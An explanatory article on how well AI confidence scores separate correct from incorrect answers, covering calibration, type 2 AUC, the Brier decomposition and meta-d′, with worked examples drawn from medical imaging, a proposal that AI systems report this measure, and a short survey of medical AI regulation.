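# Metacognitive sensitivity of AI confidence, and why it matters in medicine

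## Confidence, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, which rates how likely the answer is to be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well these scores separate a system's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The term comes from psychology, where researchers ask people to make a judgement and then rate how sure they are of it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Someone with a strong bias in either direction can still be surer when right than when wrong.

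Researchers now apply the same measures to AI, which they can do without deciding whether a machine has anything like self-knowledge. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, leave that question open and examine only whether confidence ratings predict performance.

A radiologist may know from published tests that an AI system reads 90% of scans correctly, but that figure is the same for every scan and can't be used to identify which readings are likely to be wrong. A confidence score can differ from scan to scan, so the radiologist can use it to decide which scans to check again. A hospital can also use it for deferral, which means passing a case to a human because the system's confidence is too low. Both uses depend on the score being lower when the system is wrong than when it is right.

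### Where confidence scores come from

An image classifier's final layer computes a probability for each possible label, and the highest of these is the usual confidence score. If a network assigns 0.93 to "pneumonia" and 0.07 to "no pneumonia", its answer is pneumonia and its confidence is 93%. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, a survey, defines confidence this way for every pixel of a scan. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also describe ensemble methods, which run several versions of a model on the same input and estimate confidence from how much their outputs vary.

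Language models offer more ways to measure confidence. They write in tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. On an open question, they can combine the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, usually with a correction for length, because multiplying more probabilities makes a long answer look less likely. They can also ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. The simplest method is to ask the model to write a number, such as "80%", after its answer.

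These scores do not all measure the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers were penalized. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of questions, was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the model passed when wrong answers were penalized. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the best current systems. Still, a claim about "the model's confidence" is hard to interpret unless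 it specifies which score was used. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities have tended to separate right from wrong answers better than stated numbers do.

### Two ways for a score to be good

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy across a set of answers, not for a single answer. A system is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and the same match holds at every other confidence level.

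The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. The ideal error is zero. The analyst chooses the number of bins, and that choice affects the error. For one of the signals that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the error was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same 842 questions.

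The common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the type 2 AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer in such a pair has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, now an old model, on multiple-choice questions.

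AUC stands for "area under the curve". Each point on the curve corresponds to a confidence cut-off, which could also be used to decide which answers to defer. Answers above the cut-off count as high-confidence, and the curve plots the share of correct answers above it against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area is close to 1 when nearly all of a system's correct answers have higher confidence than any of its incorrect ones. "Type 2" refers to a judgement about one's own answer, while a type 1 judgement is about the world, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

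Type 2 AUC tends to rise with task accuracy, so psychologists also use meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which measure metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance.

### Two systems that are right equally often

Suppose two systems read the same 100 scans and each gets 80 right. System A reports 80% confidence in every answer. System B reports 99% confidence in its 80 correct answers and 90% in its 20 errors.

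System A gives every answer 80% confidence and is correct 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0. But because its correct and incorrect answers all get the same confidence, its type 2 AUC is 0.5. A doctor who sees "80%" on a scan can't tell whether that answer is more likely to be correct than any other. This failure of calibration measures is well known, and *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn of it before reporting any results.

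System B has the opposite profile. It is right on all 80 scans where its confidence is 99%, a gap of 0.01, and wrong on all 20 where its confidence is 90%, a gap of 0.90. Weighting these gaps by the share of scans gives an expected calibration error of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. (A wide bin containing both confidence levels would give 0.172 and hide the fact that all the errors are at 90%.) Every correct answer has higher confidence than every error, so the type 2 AUC is 1.

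The two systems have nearly the same Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. Unlike the expected calibration error, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. System A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160, and System B scores 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162.

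A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, for weather forecasts, explains the tie. Fleming and Lau apply it to confidence by taking as the outcome whether one's own answer was correct. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation in a few lines. Group the answers by confidence level. Let $p_k$ be the confidence in group $k$, $q_k$ the share of its answers that are correct, $w_k$ the group's share of all answers, and $\bar{y}$ the overall accuracy. The expected squared error within one group is

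$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The term $(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the penalty for a wrong number. The term $q_k(1-q_k)$ remains even when the number is exactly right, because the group still mixes correct and incorrect answers. Averaged over all groups, this remainder equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the group accuracies around the overall accuracy. The Brier score is therefore reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, with these three terms:

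$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k w_k(\bar{y}-q_k)^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures error, so lower values are better. (Psychologists sometimes use the same word for metacognitive sensitivity.) Resolution is large when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 for both systems.

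| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 80 correct answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence on 20 errors | 80% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.188 |
| Type 2 AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.162 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.162 |

System B loses 0.162 through poor calibration and gains 0.160 through good separation, while System A neither loses nor gains. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the uncertainty term as a benchmark that a useful forecast should beat, since it equals the score of a forecaster who always states the average. System A does exactly that, so it only matches the benchmark, and System B does very slightly worse if its numbers are taken at face value.

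Resolution is closely related to type 2 AUC, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores whether higher confidence goes with correct answers or with errors. A system that gave 0% confidence to all its correct answers and 100% to all its errors would have the highest possible resolution and a type 2 AUC of 0.

Real scores can resemble this pair. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Like System A, though less strictly, stated confidence stayed near the average accuracy, which was 28% on these questions, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute its low calibration error to this.

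### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration corrects a system's later confidence scores based on how often it was right at each confidence level in past cases. System B's past answers were always right at 99% confidence and always wrong at 90%. Replacing 99% with 100% and 90% with 0% lowers its Brier score on scans of the same kind from 0.162 to 0. System A reported 80% confidence for every scan and was right 80% of the time. Recalibration can only replace that 80% with another number, the same for every scan, so the scores still won't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

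In the decomposition, perfect recalibration sets reliability to zero and leaves resolution unchanged, so the best Brier score a system can reach through recalibration is uncertainty minus resolution. This is 0 for System B and 0.160 for System A.

Most recalibration methods apply an increasing function to the scores. A strictly increasing function keeps the answers ranked in the same order, and type 2 AUC depends only on that order, so it can't change. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past results, works this way if the slope is positive. So does temperature scaling when there are two possible labels. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one number, fitted on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it surprisingly effective on the networks of its day, which were badly miscalibrated. With three or more labels, it can reorder some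 cases slightly, because the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other labels.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases but has flat sections, so it can turn different scores into ties. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), it roughly halved the expected calibration error, from 0.325 to 0.164, but a measure of how well the scores filter out errors barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076.

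Many language models seem to resemble System B. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) classifies five models as "discriminative but miscalibrated", and a correction fitted afterwards cut the calibration error across the models tested about tenfold.

The repair has limits. If all twenty past answers given at 90% confidence were wrong, the true accuracy at that level could still plausibly be as high as about 14%, so a careful analyst would not write 0%. The method also has to be flexible enough. On a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling never moves the confidence in the chosen answer below 50%, and System B's 90% needs to go much lower. The past cases must also resemble the new ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that accuracy and calibration get worse under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training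 data.

Li and Steyvers expect that only a change to the model's architecture or training would help System A. With language models, an easier fix is sometimes to take the confidence score from a different source or at a different time. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reported a type 2 AUC of 0.500 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence before solving mathematics problems, and 0.791 when it did so afterwards.

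### Why calibration still matters

Calibration still matters, because a doctor who takes System B's 90% confidence literally will expect 18 of those 20 answers to be right, when all 20 are wrong.

Assigning costs to errors and second readings shows the harm from poor calibration. Suppose a second reading by a radiologist costs 1 unit and always catches an error, while an error that slips through costs 8. A second reading is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above one in eight, so the rule is to send any scan with confidence below 87.5% for one. Under this rule, all 100 of System A's scans get a second reading, at a cost of 100. With its raw scores, none of System B's scans do, and its 20 errors cost 160. System B therefore does worse than System A, even though B has perfect metacognitive sensitivity and A has none. After recalibration, only System B's 20 errors get a second reading,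 and the cost falls to 20.

A hospital that does a fixed number of second readings, say 20, would not need the recalibration, because it only needs to rank the cases and take the 20 with the lowest scores. When a decision weighs one harm against another, as most treatment decisions do, the doctor needs accurate probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that miscalibrated disease probabilities lead to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment, and recommends assessing calibration alongside discrimination, the ability to tell patients with a condition from those without it.

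Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) go further and put calibration first. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, they consider ranking measures such as type 2 AUC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. That is fair when a user sees raw scores and has no past cases with which to correct them. It is less convincing for a hospital that keeps records, because the hospital can use them to recalibrate the scores but cannot make the scores separate correct answers from errors if they don't already. Their case for calibration also relies on this separation. Of two models that are right 90% of the time, they prefer the one whose errors stand out from its correct answers, and they credit this to calibration. Yet they also note that a model with a constant 70% confidence and 70% accuracy is perfectly calibrated. None of that model's errors stand out. According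 to Servajean and Servajean, the user misreads the score if it lacks calibration, and the score carries no information without metacognitive sensitivity.

### Type 2 AUC and diagnostic AUC

Medical papers often report AUCs, but nearly all of these measure something other than metacognitive sensitivity. The diagnostic AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The type 2 AUC instead compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. Li and Steyvers explicitly state that their AUC is not the usual one.

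An example with four patients, of whom only the first has the disease, shows that the two can differ. Systems C and D each give every patient a disease score and classify any score above 50% as "disease". Their confidence is the probability they assign to their verdict, so a disease score of 30% becomes "healthy" with 70% confidence.

| Patient | Truth | C: disease score | C: verdict and confidence | D: disease score | D: verdict and confidence |
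|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease | 90% | Disease, 90% (right) | 45% | Healthy, 55% (wrong) |
| 2 | Healthy | 80% | Disease, 80% (wrong) | 55% | Disease, 55% (wrong) |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | Healthy, 60% (right) | 10% | Healthy, 90% (right) |
| 4 | Healthy | 30% | Healthy, 70% (right) | 5% | Healthy, 95% (right) |

System C gives the sick patient a higher disease score than any healthy one, so its diagnostic AUC is 1. But it makes one error with 80% confidence, which is higher than its confidence in two of its three correct verdicts, so its type 2 AUC is 1/3, worse than chance. A clinician who used its confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would be misled. System D ranks the sick patient above only two of the three healthy ones, so its diagnostic AUC is 2/3. But it is less confident in both its errors than in either of its correct verdicts, so its type 2 AUC is 1.

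The type 2 AUC also depends on the threshold. If System C's threshold moves from 50% to 85%, all four verdicts are right. The diagnostic AUC is still 1, since it doesn't use a threshold, but the type 2 AUC is undefined because there are no errors to compare with the correct verdicts. A published diagnostic AUC, however high, therefore can't substitute for a type 2 AUC. Calculating the type 2 AUC requires going back to the individual cases, applying the threshold that the clinic will use, marking each verdict right or wrong, and comparing the confidence scores of the two groups.

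## The proposal that AI systems report their metacognitive sensitivity

Doctors who use an AI system rarely have the past cases needed to calculate its type 2 AUC. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems report such a measure along with their answers. The paper contains no new data. It cites evidence that people trust an AI system more when it gives high confidence ratings, even if its answers are no more accurate, and argues that users therefore also need to know the system's metacognitive sensitivity.

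Reporting an AI system's metacognitive sensitivity is intended to help users decide how far to trust the system and how to combine its answer with their own judgement. The proposal treats these as separate problems, because a doctor might trust a system to the right degree and still weigh its advice badly.

### Four kinds of report

Lee and colleagues list four things that an AI system could report. The examples here are for a prostate scan.

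| Report | Example | Can it differ between scans? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, or long-run accuracy | "Cancer", or "right on 80% of scans" | The decision can, the accuracy can't |
| Confidence in one decision | "85% sure" | Yes |
| Long-run metacognitive sensitivity | "Type 2 AUC of 0.75" | No |
| An explanation | "There is a dark, lens-shaped patch" | Yes |

Doctors can use an AI system's long-run metacognitive sensitivity to judge how seriously to take its confidence scores. They can't use it to identify which verdicts are wrong, because it is the same for every scan. A drop in confidence from 95% to 60% is a good reason to look again if the type 2 AUC is close to 1, but not if it is 0.5.

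Lee and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can raise trust without improving accuracy. *Knowing (not) to know* reports more encouraging results from experiments in which human experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Explanations of the AI's logic brought the experts' confidence closer to their actual performance, and they delegated more often.

### What pairs of people gain from sharing confidence

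Much of the argument rests on experiments with pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed both members of each pair two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six striped patches arranged in a circle. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. The partners then saw each other's choices. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and in most of the experiments they then learned which display was correct.

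The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, $s$, from how steeply their choices shifted as the contrast difference grew. They compared four models of what partners share, each of which predicts the pair's sensitivity. The last two columns give the predictions for two equally sensitive partners and for a pair in which one partner has a fifth of the other's sensitivity.

| What the partners share | Predicted sensitivity of the pair | Partners at 1 and 1 | Partners at 1 and 0.2 |
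|---|---|---|---|
| Only choices, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | $(s_1+s_2)/2$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only choices, but feedback shows them who is better and they follow that person | $\max(s_1,s_2)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Choices and confidence | $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| The sensory signal itself and how noisy it is | $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$ | 1.41 | 1.02 |

Under the confidence formula, a weak partner can make the pair less accurate than its better member alone. Suppose each person reports the strength of their evidence divided by their own noise, so that a large number means high confidence. Every report then has the same amount of noise, while its average size is proportional to the person's sensitivity. If the pair adds the two reports and decides by the total, the signal grows to $s_1+s_2$ and the noise to $\sqrt{2}$. A partner with a fifth of the other's sensitivity adds a fifth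 as much signal but just as much noise. For the pair to beat its better member, the weaker partner needs more than $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

The results fit this formula best. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar ability did better together than the better member did alone, which neither of the models without confidence can explain. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither, at random on each trial. The pairs gained when both partners had the same noise, but had no reliable gain when the noise was unequal. In most cases where the weaker partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the stronger partner's, the pair did worse than the stronger partner alone.

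Two further experiments tested talking and feedback separately. Fourteen pairs who could share only their choices, but learned the right answer after each trial, did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still did better than either member alone.

A Wellcome Trust press release, Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists* (2010), attributes bad joint decisions to team members who are incompetent and don't know it. Under the formula, however, a weak partner does harm even when reporting confidence accurately, because the pair gives both reports equal weight. If the pair instead weighted each report by that person's sensitivity, it would reach the sensitivity in the last row of the table, which is never below that of the better member. Participants in the second experiment couldn't do this because the noise changed at random without their knowledge.

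Doctors benefit when an AI system's accuracy is public. Lee and colleagues conclude from the experiment that a system should report its long-run accuracy as well as its confidence, and the formulas support this. They also conclude that taking a partner's advice helps only when the two perform at similar levels. This second conclusion is too strong, because a doctor who knows that a system performs worse than they do can give its confidence less weight and still benefit a little.

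Bahrami and colleagues assumed that both partners report their confidence accurately. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) examined what happens when people differ in how accurately they do so. Sixteen pairs did a similar task and bet between 20p and £1 on each answer as a measure of confidence. A program adjusted the contrast to keep everyone right about 71% of the time, so differences in accuracy couldn't explain the results. Pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity gained more from deciding together (a correlation of 0.59).

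This is the most direct support for the proposal among the studies of human pairs, but it is weak. With 16 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.84, and a correlation can't show that metacognitive sensitivity caused the gain.

The pairs also failed to work out whose bets were more informative. On each trial, the person who bet more had more influence on the joint decision. Those who had earned more so far, a rough sign of better metacognitive sensitivity, had no extra influence, and Pescetelli and colleagues found no evidence that the pairs learned to give them more over time. An explicit report of each person's metacognitive sensitivity might help pairs do this, though nobody in the experiment received one.

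### A prostate scan

Lee and colleagues apply their argument to prostate cancer on MRI. Cancer looks different in the prostate's peripheral zone than in its transition zone. A bright patch on a diffusion-weighted image, which shows how freely water moves through tissue, suggests cancer in the peripheral zone, while a dark patch suggests it in the transition zone. A system that learned to apply the first rule to both zones could dismiss a dark tumour in the transition zone with high confidence.

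The example simplifies clinical practice, where radiologists judge the transition zone mainly on T2-weighted scans, a different kind of image. But real systems can make different mistakes in the two zones. ReachMD's *Evaluating AI in Prostate MRI* (2025) describes a system that tended to miss small or subtle tumours in the peripheral zone, while its false alarms included unusual nodules in the transition zone.

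The example also assumes that the system and the doctor are about equally accurate, which is realistic. *Artificial intelligence models vs radiologists*, a meta-analysis, found that AI systems detected 90% of clinically significant prostate cancers and radiologists detected 89%. The systems correctly cleared 69% of patients without such a cancer and radiologists cleared 60%, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

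Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each right on 80 of 100 scans and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 32 scans, and each is right on 16 of those, so the doctor can't use average accuracy to decide which verdict to prefer.

Now suppose the system has high confidence in three-quarters of its right verdicts and a quarter of its wrong ones, which gives it a type 2 AUC of 0.75. When the doctor and the system disagree, the doctor accepts the system's verdict only if its confidence is high. That happens on 16 scans, and the system is right on 12 of them. On the other 16, the doctor keeps the original verdict and is right on 12. The doctor's total rises from 80 correct scans to 88. With a type 2 AUC of 0.5, the same rule would leave it at 80. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because some scans are hard for everyone and so real mistakes overlap.

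A simpler rule, which *Does interaction matter?* examines for pairs of people, is to always take the more confident answer. The rule works only if both parties use the confidence scale in a similar way. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that human partners' ratings tend to converge over repeated trials. An image classifier with fixed scores does not adjust in this way, so the doctor has to learn how often it is right when it reports 90% confidence.

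An overall figure can also hide the mistake in the example. Suppose 70 of the 100 scans have a suspicious patch in the peripheral zone and 30 have one in the transition zone. The system makes 10 mistakes in each zone, all with low confidence in the peripheral zone and all with high confidence in the transition zone. Its 80 correct verdicts all have high confidence. Its overall type 2 AUC is again 0.75, but the figure is 1 in the peripheral zone and 0.5 in the transition zone, where a third of its confident verdicts are wrong. The doctor would need a separate figure for each zone.

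This matters even more if no doctor checks the AI's confident verdicts. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, compared two measures of uncertainty for identifying scans on which AI could rule out prostate cancer with high confidence, to save radiologists' time. *Evaluating an AI-driven triaging workflow for MRI-based clinically significant prostate cancer diagnosis* simulated a similar system using scans from 500 men at four European centres. Under such a system, radiologists might never see a tumour that the AI confidently dismissed.

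### Showing the measure to a doctor

Lee and colleagues concede that most people would not know from a meta-d′ of 3.2 whether to trust a system's next answer. Meta-d′ is on the same scale as d′, which measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. An unbiased observer who sees both kinds equally often and has a d′ of 3.2 is right about 95% of the time. A system with a meta-d′ of 3.2 has confidence that separates its right answers from its wrong ones as well as that observer's confidence would if the observer based it on all the evidence available for each decision. This is very high. Participants in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* had an average meta-d′ of 0.09 in the group with human guidance and 0.13 in the group with AI guidance.

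The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, may be easier to interpret because its ideal value is 1. But a high M-ratio doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. A system whose d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.5 has an M-ratio of 1, although it is right only about 60% of the time and its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues suggest two ways to present the measure. One is a graded scale like a thermometer, from no metacognitive sensitivity to high, with a short explanation of the term. The other is 5 to 10 minutes of training, in which users watch one AI agent with high metacognitive sensitivity and one with low, and then answer questions about which agent's confidence deserves more trust. Lee and colleagues test neither, and they write that researchers still need to find out whether the measure helps people more than percent correct alone.

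A doctor judging a single scan might not need the extra report if the system is well calibrated, because the doctor could act on the confidence score without knowing the type 2 AUC. If the system were calibrated but had no metacognitive sensitivity, like System A, the doctor would soon notice that its scores hardly varied. The report seems more useful to a hospital that is choosing between systems, or to one that hasn't checked the scores on its own patients.

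Lee and colleagues leave open whether the system itself or an outside monitor should measure metacognitive sensitivity. They note that AI systems can be biased in their confidence judgements, so a system's reports about its own confidence may be unreliable too. Either the system or the monitor would need the correct answers to calculate the measure. For prostate scans, these come largely from biopsies. Doctors rarely biopsy a man whose scan looks clear, so a missed cancer may take years to appear in the records.

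The calculation also needs many mistakes to be precise. With 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, a measured type 2 AUC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.86, and separate figures for each zone would be even less certain. An outside body that pools results from many hospitals could do the calculation better than any single hospital.

Some medical tasks don't fit the existing measures. Meta-d′ applies to choices between fixed options, and Lee and colleagues say that few if any measures work well for continuous decisions, such as setting a drone's speed and height. Outlining a tumour raises the same difficulty, because an outline can be slightly or badly wrong.

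### What regulators and journals ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what developers should submit for devices that use AI. The agency's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of documents it will publish if resources permit.

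*AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the guidance encourages developers to describe the model's architecture, test it on representative populations, address bias and monitor performance after release. A developer could do all of this without comparing the system's confidence on right and wrong outputs.

The FDA (2026) has since published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, but the paper sets no requirements. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA paper's plan for a two-stage evaluation, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the tests might examine whether a device "explains uncertainty". This comes closer to the proposal, but a device could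 explain its uncertainty clearly and still be as uncertain about its right answers as its wrong ones.

Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give users instructions that cover accuracy and, where applicable, help them interpret the output. Article 15 requires the systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and the makers to declare the metrics they used. Neither article prescribes a metric, so a maker could declare a type 2 AUC, but could instead declare only percent correct or a diagnostic AUC. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply to such devices.

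Medical journals use reporting checklists for research papers. Under TRIPOD+AI, which covers studies of prediction models, authors should report how they evaluated performance, for example discrimination (what the diagnostic AUC measures, not the type 2 AUC) and calibration. Under CLAIM, which covers AI in medical imaging, they should report estimates of diagnostic accuracy and analyze the cases that the system got wrong. Neither checklist has a specific item on whether the system was less confident in those cases. Authors who follow CLAIM already have to identify the errors, so if the system gives confidence scores, they could calculate a type 2 AUC with little extra work.

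## Comparing language models whose accuracy differs

Type 2 AUC tends to rise with accuracy, so a hospital using it to compare two AI systems could wrongly conclude that the more accurate one is also better at judging its own answers. Steyvers and Peters report that larger language models tend to have higher metacognitive sensitivity, but larger models also tend to be more accurate, which may fully explain the difference.

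Fleming and Lau use an extreme case to explain the link between accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity. Someone who guesses throughout a two-choice task is right half the time by luck, and has no evidence to tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones. As people get better at the task, luck accounts for fewer of their correct answers, so their confidence can better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

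The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an ideal observer, who bases confidence on all the evidence behind each decision. With a d′ of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has a type 2 AUC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, these rise to 84% and 0.80. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of stimulus are equally common and that the observer favours neither answer. The observer uses all the evidence in both cases, so the difference in type 2 AUC comes entirely from how well the observer does the task.

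Servajean and Servajean argue that almost all studies of language models' metacognitive sensitivity have this flaw. They recommend meta-d′, the standard measure in psychology, wherever the task allows it.

### How meta-d′ works

Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, which models how an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Suppose the task is to say whether a scan shows a tumour. In the model, each scan gives the observer a number, $x$, that measures how strong the evidence for a tumour is. For each kind of scan, $x$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $-d'/2$ for clear scans and $+d'/2$ for scans with a tumour. So d′ is the distance between the two centres, and the larger it is, the less the distributions overlap.

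The observer answers "tumour" whenever $x$ is above a criterion, $c$. Researchers can't see $x$, but they can work out d′ and $c$ from two proportions. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of tumours that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of clear scans on which the observer reports one:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations. An observer who reports 84% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 16% of clear scans has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0.

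Confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 need four more cut-offs above $c$ and four below it. If $x is just above $c$, the observer answers "tumour" with a confidence of 1. If $x$ is above the highest cut-off, the confidence is 5. Errors tend to get low ratings because a scan without a tumour rarely produces a value of $x$ far above $c$.

These settings determine how often each rating should occur. Call the cut-offs on the "tumour" side $c_1$ to $c_6$, where $c_1$ is the criterion itself and $c_6$ is infinity. If a scan has a tumour and the observer reports it, the probability of rating $k$ is

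$$P(k \mid \text{tumour, "tumour"}) = \frac{\Phi(c_{k+1} - d'/2) - \Phi(c_k - d'/2)}{1 - \Phi(c_1 - d'/2)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. For a false alarm, $-d'/2$ becomes $+d'/2$, because $x$ now comes from the other distribution. Matching formulas cover the "no tumour" answers.

To find meta-d′, the analyst works backwards from the ratings. Let $n_{k,s,r}$ be the number of times the observer gave rating $k$ to a scan of type $s$ after response $r$. The analyst tries different values, $\delta$, in place of d′, adjusts the confidence cut-offs for each one, and calculates how well the model predicts the ratings:

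$$\log L(\delta) = \sum_{k,s,r} n_{k,s,r}\,\log P_\delta(k \mid s, r)$$

Meta-d′ is the value of $\delta$ that maximizes this sum, with the criterion held at its observed position relative to d′. The formula predicts only the rating, given each answer, so the fit depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It does not depend on how many there were of each.

In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise only to the evidence behind its confidence ratings. Its decisions stayed just as accurate, but its M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) fell to about 0.64. The observer was right 84% of the time, but its confidence was no more informative than that of an ideal observer who is right 74% of the time.

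### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without its reasoning mode, and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models had to classify text as positive or negative in the sentiment task, and sentences as coming from speech or writing in the source task. In the missing-word task, the researchers had deleted a "the" from about half the sentences, and the models had to detect whether one was missing.

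Each model judged 20,000 texts in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other tasks. Each text was presented in a new conversation, and one prompt asked for both the answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
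| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

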